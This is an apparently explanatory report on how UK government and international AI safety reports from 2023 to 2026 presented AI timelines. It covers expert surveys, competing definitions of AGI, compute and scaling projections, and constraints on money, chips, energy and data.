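# How government and intergovernmental reports summarised AI timelines, 2023 to 2025

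## The reports, who commissioned them and what they were asked to do

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A complete timeline includes a level, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give even odds that AI will match people at most intellectual work by 2040. Such estimates matter to governments because a regulator can wait for better evidence if it has twenty years to prepare, but not if it has three.

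Between October 2023 and January 2025, officials and scientists produced three documents to tell policymakers what researchers knew about how fast AI would advance. The documents were due in time for international summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). None of their summaries gives a year for the arrival of human-level AI, although the first document includes several dates later on. This is partly because of what the writers were asked to do and partly because of the terms they chose for their subject.

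### The GO-Science paper, October 2023

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser. Between April and September 2023, its staff read the literature and consulted more than 50 experts for the government's paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (the "GO-Science paper" from here on). "Frontier AI" was the government's name for the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

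The experts included Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks. University philosophers, economists and computer scientists also took part, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM, and officials from 18 departments and public bodies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. GO-Science thanked these people for help given "often with unreasonable deadlines". It wrote the text itself, credited no individual author, and said the views in the paper were not necessarily those of anyone on the list.

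The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, as an annex to its own discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. Eight outside reviewers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had commented on the discussion paper, but DSIT did not have to accept their comments. DSIT stated on its web page for *Frontier AI* that the discussion paper did not represent government policy, and GO-Science put the same caveat at the start of its annex.

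GO-Science wanted to help policymakers test their plans. Its staff summarised expert views, set out the main uncertainties and described five possible futures for 2030. These scenarios explore what AI abilities people might have to deal with by that year, rather than forecasting when a particular ability will arrive.

### The interim report, May 2024

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a report on frontier AI, which the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) described as "international, independent and inclusive". The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner and member of the United Nations' scientific advisory board, to lead it. According to a UK government press release from the same day (2023), the report was to assess existing research on the capabilities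 and risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for further research.

A team asked to assess existing research can report timeline forecasts that other people have published, but making its own forecast would be a different task.

The UK government published the rules for the report on 1 February 2024, in a document of principles and procedures titled *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They gave the Chair, Bengio, the final decision on the report's scope, writers and text. An Expert Advisory Panel of national nominees was to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If the panel could not agree, the Chair would decide. A member who still objected could ask for a footnote or appendix recording the objection, but no government had a veto. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one of the models for these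 principles.

Two of the rules affected whether the report could include a date. The first required writers to mark expert consensus where it existed and, where it did not, to explain who disagreed and why. Since experts' estimates are decades apart, writers following this rule would tend to describe the spread. The second required them to stay neutral on policy and recommend nothing. Because of the second rule, Bengio's team declined to discuss how regulation might change the pace of AI progress, though they acknowledged that the pace depends partly on what governments do. Their analysis therefore left out one of the factors that would determine any date.

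The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), or "interim report", took six months to produce and appeared in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts worked on it. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a panel member. Some nominees were serving officials, including Britain's, Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser whose office had written the GO-Science paper. A group of 16 drafted the report, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer and guidance from a larger group of senior advisers. The UK's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat and the Crown held the copyright, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

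AI research moves too fast for peer review to keep up, so the report did not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. It committed instead to citing only high-quality sources, judged by six criteria. A good source makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, describes and defends its methods, is open about their limits, and has influenced the scientific community. These criteria suit laboratory results better than forecasts, because a forecast can meet all six and still be wrong by thirty years.

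### The 2025 report, January 2025

Under the rules, the second publication was expected in the last quarter of 2024. It came out on 29 January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the "2025 report", and Bengio's team presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month. Bengio remained chair, the writers still had full discretion, and the report again made no policy recommendations. The writers also kept the six criteria for sources but now called them "indicators".

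The panel grew to 33 when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined, and the drafting group nearly doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had 96 expert contributors in total. The report states that number, and its list of contributors adds up to it: the Chair, 33 panel members, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers and 32 senior advisers. The UK government's web page for the report credits 100 experts, and the British and French ministers wrote of "over 90" in their joint foreword.

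Outside review changed more than anything else between the interim report and the 2025 report. The secretariat thanked five British organisations for their feedback on the interim report. For the 2025 report it listed 19 civil society bodies and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Companies with a commercial stake in the subject commented on the text, officials sat on the panel, and the writers took up comments where they thought it necessary, though neither companies nor governments could insist on changes. The UK government's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong.

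The report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024 and appeared eight weeks after that cut-off. Later in December, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. They were good enough that Bengio added a note at the front to supplement what the report said about the pace of progress. He wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

The reports also share several contributors. Bengio, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid all reviewed the DSIT paper and then worked on the interim report. McDermid, Nick Jennings and Helen Margetts advised GO-Science in 2023 and served as senior advisers to both international reports. Hinton advised GO-Science and later joined the 2025 report. The field is small, so this overlap is not improper, but it makes any agreement between the three documents about the pace of AI weaker evidence than agreement between three independent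 assessments would be.

### The updates of 2025 and the second full report

Because a yearly report dates quickly, Bengio's team began issuing short supplements called Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), subtitled *First Key Update*, came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November and covered technical safeguards. In the announcement, AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the team described its aim as giving decision-makers timely updates before the next full edition. That edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) or "2026 report", drew on more than 100 experts. It came out on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. The writers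 again had full discretion. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) put the number of nominating countries at 29, one fewer than before; the UN, the EU and the OECD stayed on the panel.

### Compute, scaling and benchmarks

Much of the evidence in these reports is about how developers build models and how researchers test them, and it uses a few technical terms.

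Developers train a model by running a huge amount of text or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts the data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying two decimal numbers takes one FLOP. The interim report gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model trained on 6,144 chips for 50 days.

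Scaling means improving models by increasing the compute and data used to train them. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as compute and data grow, which they call a scaling law. The curve does not show which practical skills will appear or when, and officials warned in the DSIT paper that nobody could reliably predict this.

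A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare models with each other and with people. One benchmark in the GO-Science paper, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and by September 2023 several leading models scored above 85% on it. GO-Science cautioned that such scores can overstate a model's ability if the test problems were in its training data.

### Frontier AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

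The documents use three different names for advanced AI, and only one of them names something that could have an arrival date.

For the Bletchley summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The best model in any year is therefore frontier AI, so it makes no sense to ask when frontier AI will arrive. The term suited the summit because ministers wanted to discuss the newest systems without having to say how capable those systems were.

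Bengio's commission had also used the term "frontier AI", but his team wrote about general-purpose AI instead. In both international reports, a model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, easily met this definition. So did AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because the tasks can all be within a single field. DSIT had treated AlphaFold as it stood in 2023 as "narrow" AI and left it out, so the border between the categories is less firm than the labels suggest. General-purpose AI already existed when Bengio's team began work, so again there was no arrival date to predict. The team could instead ask how quickly it would improve, and reported that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

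Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the term that forecasters can put a date on, because most researchers agree that it does not describe the models of 2023 or 2024. They agree on little else about it. GO-Science defined AGI as human-level performance or better across "most cognitive tasks". The 2025 report requires "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and notes that the term has no universal definition. A system that outperforms people at law, accountancy and programming but cannot learn a new job on the spot, as an apprentice does, might well meet the first definition and fail the second. A forecaster could therefore give two dates many years apart, depending on the definition, without changing any beliefs about the technology.

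GO-Science therefore expected people to dispute whether a given system was AGI, even once it existed. GO-Science also thought that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, and a model can be dangerous while it still lags behind people in some respects. Bengio's team mentioned AGI mainly to warn readers against confusing it with general-purpose AI, which the interim report calls "a much weaker concept".

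Vocabulary alone does not explain the missing date. The writers could have collected estimates for a narrower milestone, such as when an AI system can do a month of a programmer's work unaided. GO-Science came closer to this when it listed abilities that the models of 2023 lacked, including better memory, better planning and more autonomy. It noted that most definitions of AGI would require these abilities, but said it was unclear how they would develop. For dates, it still asked the experts about AGI.

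## Expert opinion and surveys in the reports

The UK government's GO-Science paper gave estimates of when AGI will arrive only in paragraph 33. It reported that in surveys from 2011 to 2022, the year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for an "initial AGI" ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought AGI would never arrive. Several people at frontier laboratories considered some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, which from October 2023 means between 2028 and 2033. The paper also mentioned public surveys and prediction platforms (websites where people forecast events) with forecasts of AGI arriving "much sooner", but it quoted no year from them.

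Of these figures, only the 2040 to 2068 range includes the capability level, date and probability that a complete timeline needs. The consulted experts gave dates without probabilities, so someone who answered 2025 may have meant that AGI was more likely than not by then, or only that they could not rule it out.

GO-Science staff wrote in an endnote that their consultation was not a large survey and that they made "no claim of a statistically representative sample", though they thought the range of answers showed how uncertain experts were. They named 50 people in the acknowledgements, including a clinical researcher in ophthalmology, a law professor and a professor of swarm engineering. Only nine of the 50 worked for a company that GO-Science listed as a frontier developer: seven at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and none at Meta. The phrase "Several at Frontier laboratories"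 may therefore refer to a few colleagues at one company.

A range from 2025 to 2070 also depends only on the earliest and latest years named. It would be the same if 45 of the 50 people had said 2040, or if the answers had been spread evenly over the period.

The executive summary includes none of these figures, nor any other date for AGI. GO-Science wrote there only that debate had intensified on "whether or when" AGI might arrive. The only future year in the summary is 2030, the year in which its scenarios take place.

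### Where 2040 and 2068 come from

GO-Science gave no reference for the survey range in paragraph 33. The notes to the first sentence of paragraph 21 cite the surveys. They list six works, one of them twice. The oldest is a 1973 article, and the other five are from the right period.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a conference in Oxford. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Bostrom approached four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The other two surveys came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues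 surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences for *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Survey | Who answered | What they put a date on | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at one conference | Human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | 170 people in four groups | A machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
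| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machine-learning authors, about a fifth of those invited | Unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2019 | People at three AI conferences | AI that can automate 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | 2068 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | More than 700 machine-learning authors, 17% of those invited | The same as in 2016 | 2059 |

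GO-Science did not state which survey supplied which end of its range, but 2040 very likely comes from Müller and Bostrom and 2068 from Gruetzemacher, because those years match the surveys' medians. Gruetzemacher's respondents gave even odds that AI could automate 99% of paid tasks within 50 years of 2018.

The earliest and latest dates in GO-Science's range refer to different levels of capability. A machine that matches a typical person in most professions could still be far from automating 99% of all paid tasks. Gruetzemacher also asked about 90% of tasks, and the median answer was 25 years, or 2043. If GO-Science had used that figure, its range would have ended at 2061, the latest date from the other surveys. It labelled all five surveys "human level AI", so a reader of paragraph 33 cannot tell how much of the 28-year spread comes from disagreement about the technology and how much comes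 from different definitions.

AI Impacts found an even larger effect within a single survey. In 2016 it split its respondents at random and asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. It asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2138.

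These two forecasts are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the 77-year gap came from the wording and is unlikely to reflect a difference between the two groups of people. One possible reason is that AI Impacts had first asked the second group about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and people who picture a surgeon at work think of more obstacles than people who picture "tasks".

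GO-Science left the 2138 figure out of its range. Including it would have made the range 2040 to 2138, more than three times as wide.

### Which way the errors run

In paragraphs 20, 21 and 29 to 33, GO-Science gave several reasons to be wary of such figures. It did not say which reasons suggest that a date is too early, too late or merely imprecise, which a policymaker would need to know to correct it.

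GO-Science noted that surveys use different questions and that experts disagree about which abilities would count as AGI. These differences mostly just widen the range of dates, but they create a bias when a reader applies a date given for one definition to another. GO-Science's definition of AGI covered only most cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be better and cheaper than people. Because that test is much harder, 2059 and 2061 are probably too late as dates for AGI in GO-Science's sense, even if the respondents were right.

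GO-Science's source for the prediction platforms was a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system. This source has the opposite problem, because a weakly general system is a lower bar than AGI, and forecasters unsurprisingly expected it sooner.

A small sample makes a median unreliable without pushing it in either direction. The 2011 survey had 35 respondents, so a few different people at the conference could have shifted the result by years. Self-selection is a more serious problem because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend conferences and answer questions about it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, respondents from the AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, while the most-cited authors gave 2050. Gruetzemacher's respondents from a conference on human-level AI also gave earlier dates than those from the two general conferences.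 Self-selection probably made the dates in these surveys too early, perhaps by a decade.

The AI Impacts surveys avoid part of this problem because they started from lists of published authors, but most of the people invited did not reply. The UK government's DSIT paper gives response rates of 17% for the 2022 survey and 20% for the 2016 survey. If, for example, half of the 2022 respondents had expected human-level AI before 2060, they would have made up 8.5% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could then have been anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the non-respondents agreed with them, to 91.5%, if all of the non-respondents did.

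DSIT reported that the researchers behind two of the three surveys it used had checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and had found no significant bias. As DSIT pointed out, they could only compare characteristics they had measured, and a person's interest in AGI is hard to measure from outside. GO-Science's source for its complaints about survey design was an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about a widely repeated figure for the risk of extinction, not about AI timelines.

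GO-Science warned that numerical forecasts may miss what people can achieve by combining several AI systems, the effect of laws and company culture, and whether the public accepts the technology. Forecasts will be too late if they ignore combinations of systems, and too early if they ignore laws that slow development. Public acceptance affects when people use an ability more than when it first exists, so it matters little to a date for AGI but a great deal to a date for mass unemployment. GO-Science aimed this criticism at quantitative models. Experts who answer a survey may have allowed for all of these factors or none, and readers cannot tell which from the answers.

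GO-Science's sharpest criticism was that many of the experts who claimed AGI was imminent had a financial interest in it, and that companies needed people to believe their models were powerful in order to attract investment and users. GO-Science thought it "highly likely", which means 80 to 90% on the paper's probability yardstick, that this influenced what industry figures said in public and in private. It gave no comparable probability for AGI itself.

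DSIT's notes, for example, quote a claim Anthropic made in fundraising material that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors who believed this had a strong reason to invest immediately.

GO-Science was right to mention the pressure towards early dates, which is the main direction of pressure, but its argument has gaps. People who expect AGI soon have a reason to work at a company that is trying to build it, so laboratory staff would give earlier dates than academics even if nobody had shares. The incentive can also reverse, since a company that faces regulation may prefer officials to think that dangerous abilities are far away. GO-Science also didn't examine the motives of sceptics. A professor who has spent a career on a rival approach has something to lose if larger neural networks turn out to be enough.

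Independent experts generally could not examine the most advanced models. GO-Science accepted that people inside the companies "may have more certainty about timescales and capabilities of their next generation". When models are improving, outsiders who judge by the latest public release will tend to give dates that are too late. But companies usually release a model within months of finishing it, while the forecasts of laboratory staff and the surveys differed by decades, so access cannot explain much of the difference. The other obstacles GO-Science listed, such as secrecy about training data, poor testing tools and disagreement about how to measure progress, make everyone less certain but do not bias forecasts towards early or late dates.

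The people with the strongest motive to exaggerate have also seen the newest models. GO-Science credited these insiders with better knowledge of the next generation of models, which is a forecast of a year or two. Their advantage is much weaker for AGI in 2033, because those models do not yet exist and nobody can check the claim for a long time. It is therefore reasonable to give insiders extra weight on what is coming next year and rather less on what is coming in ten years.

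DSIT wrote that recent progress had greatly exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others, and that people had often predicted imminent breakthroughs that never came. In a note in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. In the decade before these reports, then, experts who were asked about particular tests more often predicted success too late than too early, though the field's longer history has many examples of the opposite. Neither pattern settles the date of AGI, since nobody can yet check those forecasts against the outcome. But if commercial interest is a reason to discount early dates, the recent record of underestimating progress is also a reason to discount late ones.

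### Dates in the other documents

DSIT's own paper gives different dates, in a short passage about advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. DSIT wrote that several leading companies believed they might build agents this decade that could do most economically valuable work better than human experts. It also cited some surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a more than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research inputs that reached the same figure. DSIT added that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI that generally matched human performance within twenty years.

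The table below lists every estimate in the documents of when AI will reach some level of ability, along with the main passages that discuss the future without giving a date.

| Document | Whose estimate | Event | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science paper | Surveys of 2011 to 2022 | Human-level AI, 50% chance | 2040 to 2068 | Paragraph 33 |
| GO-Science paper | Experts consulted | "Initial AGI" | 2025 to 2070, or never | Paragraph 33 |
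| GO-Science paper | Several people at frontier laboratories | Some form of AGI, as a possibility | Within 5 to 10 years | Paragraph 33 |
| GO-Science paper | Public surveys and prediction platforms | AGI | "Much sooner", no year | Paragraph 33 |
| GO-Science paper | Press reports about Google's plans | Release of systems with better planning and memory | Before 2024 | Paragraph 107 |
| DSIT paper | Several leading AI companies | Agents better than human experts at most economically valuable work | This decade | Passage on advanced AI agents |
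| DSIT paper | Median respondents in some surveys | Human-level machine intelligence, more than 10% chance | By 2035 | Same passage |
| DSIT paper | Some forecasts from past trends | Human-level machine intelligence, more than 10% chance | By 2035 | Same passage |
| DSIT paper | "Many, if not most" other researchers | AI that generally matches human performance | Not within twenty years | Same passage |
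| DSIT paper | Experts who think loss of control likely | Loss of human control over AI | None: they disagree on the timeframe | Section on loss of control |
| DSIT paper | Economists | Disruption of jobs | None | Section on labour markets |
| Interim report | Researchers on both sides of the argument about scaling | AI that performs at a broadly human level | None | Section on progress in coming years |
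| Interim report | Experts | Loss of human control over AI | None: they disagree on when | Executive summary |
| Interim report | Economists | Job losses and new jobs | None | Executive summary |
| 2025 report | Bengio | Further advances after o3 | None | Chair's note |

Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and sceptics in DSIT's four estimates disappears when one looks at the probabilities. DSIT used the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, as GO-Science had. GO-Science reported the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, and DSIT reported that they gave more than 10% by 2035, so the two figures are points on the same probability curve. DSIT's claim about most other researchers is also consistent with that curve. If the median respondent in 2022 reached 50% only in 2059, then most respondents thought human-level AI less likely than not by 2043, twenty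 years after DSIT's paper. DSIT began that part of the passage with "However", but the same person could hold all of these views without contradiction.

An official who wants to know what researchers typically expect needs the 50% date, but a 10% chance of human-level AI within twelve years may matter more when planning a power station or a pension reform, whose benefits take decades to arrive. DSIT and GO-Science each gave one of these figures in documents published on the same day, and neither document mentioned that the other figure came largely from the same people.

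The definitions change within DSIT's passage too. It moves from agents that outperform experts at most paid work to human-level machine intelligence, and then to systems that generally match people. DSIT cited a newspaper report on Demis Hassabis and a post by OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), for the companies' belief that they might succeed this decade. OpenAI's post was about superintelligence, a much higher level than any of DSIT's three definitions. Hassabis was also on GO-Science's list of advisers, so his opinion may well be a source of the early dates in both papers.

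DSIT's paper gives dates in the body but not in the conclusion, where officials wrote that advanced agents might arrive in the "not too distant future" and that some people saw no evidence for this. GO-Science's paper likewise has dates in the body but none in the passages that busy people read.

Bengio's team described the same disagreement in the interim report but gave no dates. In his foreword to the UK government's edition, Bengio said that experts disagreed especially about AI that did not exist yet. According to the report, some researchers thought that more computing power and moderate innovations could produce AI at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others thought this would take major conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable and could need "many years". That phrase is the closest the discussion comes to a timeline, although both camps could have estimated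 a year, as many of their colleagues had in the surveys.

### Surveys since 2023

The survey range in GO-Science's report was already becoming dated when the report was published in October 2023. That month, AI Impacts was collecting answers from 2,778 researchers for a new survey, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey kept AI Impacts' definition of human-level machine intelligence, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved earlier, to 2047. The odd gap between tasks and occupations remained, with 2116 as the equivalent date for the automation of every occupation. The journal version came out only in October 2025, two years after the survey.

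In the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median was 2042.

The median has therefore become earlier with each survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and 2042. If forecasters make good use of what they know, their revisions should be about as likely to go up as down, since any change they could foresee should already be in the forecast. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggest that the older forecasts were too late. This evidence is weak, because there are only three revisions, each survey had different respondents, and many of those who answered in 2023 had seen ChatGPT become famous in the previous year. But it is consistent with the experts' record on particular tests, and the revisions have brought the researchers' median forecast close to the early end of GO-Science's range.

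*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a later median date, 2050, from a panel of experts. The institute studies how well people predict events. Its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Unlike AI Impacts' definition, this one leaves out manual work, which should make the date earlier, but it sets a standard higher than most professionals can meet. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which addressed GO-Science's worry that people would dispute whether a given system was AGI.

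The institute's 2050 date is the panel's median year for AGI if it arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Together, these figures imply a chance of AGI by 2050 of roughly half of 80%, or 40%, so the year in which the panel's overall chance reaches 50% must be later than 2050. The AI Impacts and institute forecasts therefore differ by more than the eight years between 2042 and 2050, and quoting the two dates side by side as estimates of the same event would repeat the mistake in paragraph 33.

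## Trends in computing power, data and algorithms

Bengio's team gave no year for human-level AI, but in the interim, 2025 and 2026 reports they projected how much computing power developers would use to train their largest models. Readers can begin to check a projection for 2026, which they cannot yet do for a survey median of 2047.

### The projection for the end of 2026

In the UK government's interim report, Bengio's team estimated how fast the inputs to leading models had been growing. Training compute had grown about 4x a year and training datasets about 2.5x. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute, had grown between 1.5x and 3x a year. The energy used to power chips during training had grown 3x a year, and chip efficiency had grown 1.3x.

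Using three times the energy on chips that are 1.3 times as efficient gives 3.9 times the computation. Companies were therefore getting most of their extra compute by buying and powering more chips, and only a little from more efficient chips. Bengio's team also concluded that spending was the main driver. This makes the trend fragile, because companies can cut spending much faster than technical progress would slow from a lack of new ideas.

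The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40x to 100x the compute of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3x to 20x more efficient.

If compute grows 4x a year, it will increase 64x over the three years from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026. That is within the range of roughly 40x to 100x, which corresponds to annual growth of 3.4x to 4.6x. Over the same three years, efficiency would improve 3.4x if it grew 1.5x a year, and 27x if it grew 3x a year. Bengio's team gave 20x as the upper figure, perhaps because research on language models had found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 23x improvement over three years.

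Multiplying the two ranges gives the growth in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would need to match the new model using 2023 methods. The low ends give 40 × 3 = 120x, and the high ends give 100 × 20 = 2,000x. Reaching either end would require compute and efficiency to both come out low or both come out high, which is plausible because they probably move together. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and Bengio's team noted that a slowdown in training resources might also slow the search for better ways to improve models after training.

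### Why the projection gives no arrival date

Predicting the date of AGI from projected compute requires knowing how much compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. Bengio's team wrote that "no agreed methodology exists to predict the pace of advancements".

Scaling laws link training compute to a model's error in predicting text, not to any particular ability, so they only partly predict what a model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., January 2025) stated that these laws had held across increases in training compute of a millionfold to a billionfold. But they are empirical patterns and are not guaranteed to continue. Larger models also do worse on some tasks. For example, when asked for a well-known phrase with a new ending, a larger model is more likely to give the ending it has memorised. Some of these declines reverse in models that are larger still.

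The 2025 report also describes ability as growing roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar improvement. The range of 120x to 2,000x is therefore narrower than it looks, at about 2.1 to 3.3 tenfold increases. Nobody knows how many tenfold increases separate the models of 2023 from AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows 12x a year, with 4x from more compute and 3x from better methods. If AGI needs a million times the effective compute of the largest 2023 models, it arrives in 2029. If it needs a trillion times as much, it arrives in early 2035, provided the trend lasts that long. If no amount is enough, growth in effective compute never produces it. The projected growth is the same in all three cases, so anyone who forecasts AGI from compute trends, including the forecasters DSIT cited in 2023, also has to assume how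 much effective compute AGI needs.

### Whether scaling would be enough

The most important assumption is that developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods. The two camps in the interim report disagreed about this.

Researchers who expect scaling to work can point to its record. In 2019 GPT-2, then the most advanced language model, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph or count to ten. By 2024 the best models could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and score highly on university entrance exams. They were trained with far more compute and data, but most still used the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and Bengio's team found few major conceptual breakthroughs in between. If more compute and data improved roughly the same design this much, a failure in today's models is weak evidence of a permanent limit. In the 2025 report, the team added that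 nobody had scientifically established a breakdown in the main scaling laws, despite news stories about one.

Sceptics reply that current systems lack abilities of a different kind, namely causal reasoning, common sense, abstraction from a few examples, and a flexible model of how the world works. A model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" can't always answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Adding irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems made models less accurate, by 17.5% for a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Two studies also found that errors increased faster with the number of reasoning steps than they would if each step carried the same risk. This result is the most serious for AGI, because most useful work takes many steps. There is also a theoretical argument that Transformers cannot carry out every kind of reasoning that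 combines many smaller pieces, although Bengio's team thought it unclear how much this matters in practice.

The two sides disagree about whether such failures will shrink as models grow. A failure in one model cannot show which side is right, so the sceptics need to find weaknesses that persist across generations of models. Their opponents' argument is also incomplete, because they are extrapolating from predicting text to doing a scientist's job.

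Bengio's team observed that the two positions may be compatible, since models can reason less well than most people and still improve with each generation. Developers later made models much better at mathematics by training them to reason in steps, as described below. This was the kind of moderate innovation that supporters of scaling had allowed for, and it stayed within deep learning. But sceptics can fairly point out that larger models alone had not produced those gains.

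The UK government's GO-Science paper from October 2023 describes a similar split among experts (paragraph 34). Some thought more compute, data and funding would continue to deliver breakthroughs with the existing network design. Others thought scaling had limits, and that developers would need significant advances in design, algorithms and hardware to maintain the pace. Some were in between. Neither document gives the number of experts who held each view.

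The interim report and GO-Science grouped experts slightly differently. In the interim report, those who trusted scaling allowed for some new ideas, so an expert who expected a few would have belonged to that group but fallen somewhere in the middle of GO-Science's grouping. GO-Science's doubters also made a weaker claim than the interim report's sceptics. Their claim was about the pace of development, and someone who thinks progress will slow without new ideas may still expect current methods to reach AGI eventually. An official who treated the doubters and sceptics as one group could mistake a prediction of slower progress for a prediction that current methods will never reach AGI.

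### Money, chips, energy and data

GO-Science expected the next frontier models to use about ten times the compute of existing ones (paragraph 35). It said scaling could falter because of limits on compute, a plateau in the scaling laws, a shortage of high-quality training data, or slow adoption.

Bengio's team looked at the shortages in more detail. For the 2025 report, they could draw on a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. The study estimated how large a training run each physical constraint would allow by 2030.

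| Constraint | Interim report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Large technology companies have the cash for runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than the latest ones | Pre-training costs will exceed $1 billion for some models by 2027 |
| Chips | A new factory takes three to five years to build | Enough for a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 |
| Energy | One 960-megawatt data centre can power a run with about 100 times GPT-4's compute | The largest runs in 2030 will need 1 to 5 gigawatts, which is likely to be available |
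| Data | A shortage of good online text could slow scaling by 2030 | Enough text, images and other data for runs 1,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's compute |
| Moving data between chips, and processing time | No estimate | Runs become impossible somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's compute |

Bengio's team concluded in the 2025 report that it was technically feasible for training compute to keep growing at the current rate until about 2030, when a training run would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. The estimated limit from chips is well above that, but the low estimate for connections between chips is exactly 10,000 times. The low estimate for data is only 1,000 times, and if it is correct, the trend will end before 2030. The conclusion therefore relies on the middle of some very wide ranges.

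Developers have several ways to get more from limited data. Training on the same text four times is worth roughly as much as having four times the data, after which the benefit of repetition declines. If the data used in training grows 2.5x a year, however, developers would use up that fourfold increase in about eighteen months. Adding computer code to the training data improved performance on language tasks by as much as doubling the text would have. Developers can also have models generate new training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is much less certain in fields such as medical research, where checking may take months of experiments.

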